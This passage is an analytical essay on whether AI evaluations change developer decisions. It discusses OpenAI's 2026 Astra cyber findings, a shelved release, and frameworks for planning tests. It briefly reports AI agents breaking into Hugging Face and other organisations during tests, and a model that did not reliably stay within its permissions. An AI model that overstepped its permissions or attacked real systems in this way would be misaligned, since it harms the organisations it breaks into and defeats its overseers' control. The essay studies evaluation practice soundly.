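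Zhang and Esposito instead calculate what the programme would need to achieve to pay for itself. Reviewers' pay cost $7,806 a month. Assuming each complaint costs the firm $100 to handle, the programme covered that cost if it caused about 18% of the reduction in complaints by September. The calculation is helpful, but it leaves out the engineers' time.

After a stricter reviewer joined in May, average scores stopped rising even though the agent was getting better. A manager who looked only at the averages might have abandoned work that was succeeding. The findings also went out of date. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without a new evaluation, the firm could no longer have told whether the agent had changed as much as it did around its biggest update. That estimate is very rough, with a range of 1 to 21 weeks.

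This evidence comes from one firm and a preliminary paper. It shows that a company can collect findings regularly and later be unable to tell which ones mattered.

### Two decisions about Astra

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 are better evidence that a result can change a developer's plans. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes several days of internal tests on a forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. The results reached people with authority within days. The night before publication, the company concluded from the results and experts' assessments that it could not rule out cyber capabilities at the Critical level of its framework.

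After more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. By the time it made this decision, the company had paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

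OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for strengthening safeguards during training, Astra's early evaluation results and the July attack in which the company's own agents broke into Hugging Face. After that attack, OpenAI might have restricted its next model whatever the test results.

It is also hard to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. Stelling and colleagues found that the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework committed the company to halting further development at the Critical level, but gave detailed security requirements only for the level below. Outsiders therefore couldn't check what OpenAI did against a detailed standard written before the result.

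Restricting Astra prevents harm only if attackers can neither get around the restrictions nor use an equally capable model. It also obstructs people who defend computer networks. A year with few attacks would not prove that the restrictions worked, since nobody knows how many there would have been without them.

The second decision went further. On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. These tests measured alignment, meaning whether a system behaves as its developers intend, whereas the earlier ones measured what Astra could do.

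Shelving a flagship product is expensive, so this is fairly strong evidence that a bad evaluation result can outweigh commercial interests. But withholding a model from the public does not protect anyone from what it does during internal tests, such as the one in which the attack on Hugging Face began.

Two well-known cases also can't show how often results change decisions, because a cancelled release gets reported while a worrying result that executives overrule may never become public. To estimate the rate, researchers would need a list of every result that came near a threshold and what the company did next.

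### Warning, research and accountability

Release decisions are arguably too narrow a test of an evaluation's value. OpenAI announced its August finding partly to inform the public and security researchers. A bank that read the announcement had almost four weeks to look for weaknesses before Astra's release began. The finding could have helped that bank even if OpenAI had released the model without restrictions.

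Evaluations can also guide research. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026), by academics and staff from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, distinguishes between learning from an experiment and deciding whether to launch a product. A test that doesn't affect the launch may still rule out an explanation or change what a team tries next. Published results also help regulators and journalists check whether a company has kept its promises.

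These benefits still depend on someone acting differently because of the result, and outsiders often can't verify the results they read. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected more than 100,000 published results in *Evaluation Cards*. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% about half the time.

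*Reasons to Doubt the Impact of AI Risk Evaluations* (Gabriel Mukobi, 2024) argues that evaluations may not improve our understanding of AI risks much, and that better understanding may not reduce those risks, partly because commitments are hard to enforce. It also argues that evaluations could do harm by encouraging people to turn a capability into a weapon or by taking effort away from other safety work.

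The Astra decisions have since countered part of this argument by showing that a developer will sometimes act on a result even when doing so considerably harms its own interests. Anthropic's new policy, however, supports Mukobi's doubts about commitments. Nobody seems to have measured whether developers would have reduced risk more by using the money and staff for something else, such as better security.

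### Deciding what to do before seeing the result

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends that evaluators start with the decision and work backwards to the test. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might help software developers attack the power stations or other infrastructure where they work. These developers already know how to program and know the site, so there is little point in testing whether the system teaches them either. A better test is whether it helps them move between computers on the network undetected.

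Gekker and colleagues also want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test. Once the scores are in, everyone knows which threshold would allow the release, and people can easily end up arguing about whether to release instead of where the threshold should be.

A developer could write the whole plan on one page. This example, for a cyber evaluation, is invented:

| Result | Action | Who decides |
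|---|---|---|
| The model completes no attack | Release with normal monitoring and test again in three months | Head of product |
| It completes attacks on weakly protected networks only | Add filters and have outsiders test them before release | Head of safety |
| It completes attacks on well-protected networks | Restrict access, isolate further training and inform the government | Board committee |
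| The test is inconclusive | Act as if the model had done one level worse | Head of safety |

The last row matters because the first result is often inconclusive. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI knew only that it could not rule out the Critical level.

*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) advises organisations that buy AI systems to list the decisions they face, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot, before choosing what to measure. Its example is a rail operator that wants software to rank job applicants. Testing the software alone can't show whether busy recruiters will simply pick the names at the top of the list, so someone has to watch them use it.

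The next step is to record what happened. Zhang and Esposito recommend noting at the time which finding led to each change, the one fact missing from micro1's records. Chou and colleagues would also record inconclusive tests and abandoned ideas, because people otherwise remember mainly the successes and the most dramatic failures. They disagreed about how much detail to demand, since annoyed staff may fill in long forms carelessly. Executives could also write down what they intend to do before they see a result. If their plans almost never change, either the evaluation is unnecessary or they are ignoring it.

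Finding out what would have happened without an evaluation is harder. Zhang and Esposito suggest that a firm deliberately vary how intensively it evaluates its system over time. Evaluating it for some customers and not others wouldn't work, because every customer uses the same system and benefits from the same repairs. Chou and colleagues describe shadow evaluations, which compare two versions of a system by having both answer the same real requests while users see only the current version's answers. This is simple for a chatbot, but an agent that sends emails or changes files would need a realistic simulation to act in.

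These designs suit common faults, but nobody should test a safeguard against biological weapons by removing it for a random half of users. Developers could instead ask outside testers to try to get dangerous help from the system before and after the safeguard is added. Whether the testers succeed is still a surrogate outcome, but it is closer to the harm than evidence that executives changed their plans.

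### Counting the harm done by testing

A fair comparison has to include the harm evaluations cause. Some of it is direct, as when OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems broke into real organisations during cyber tests. Developers could report such incidents alongside evaluation scores, as surgeons report complications in trials. They could also report how long each evaluation delayed a release and whether the delay led to any change.

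False reassurance is harder to see. Suppose a developer will build ten dangerous models and many harmless ones. Without an evaluation, it takes moderate precautions with every model and prevents half of the harm, which is equivalent to making five of the dangerous models safe. With an evaluation, it applies strict safeguards to the models that test positive, preventing 90% of their harm, and takes no precautions with the rest. If the evaluation catches seven of the ten dangerous models, the developer prevents the equivalent of 6.3 models' harm, and the evaluation is worthwhile. If it catches only five, the figure falls to 4.5, and the public is less safe than it would have been without the evaluation.

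With these invented numbers, the evaluation has to catch at least 56% of dangerous models to do more good than harm. It no longer risks doing net harm if the developer keeps its moderate precautions after a negative result. Before relaxing those precautions, a developer needs to know how often its evaluation misses a dangerous model.
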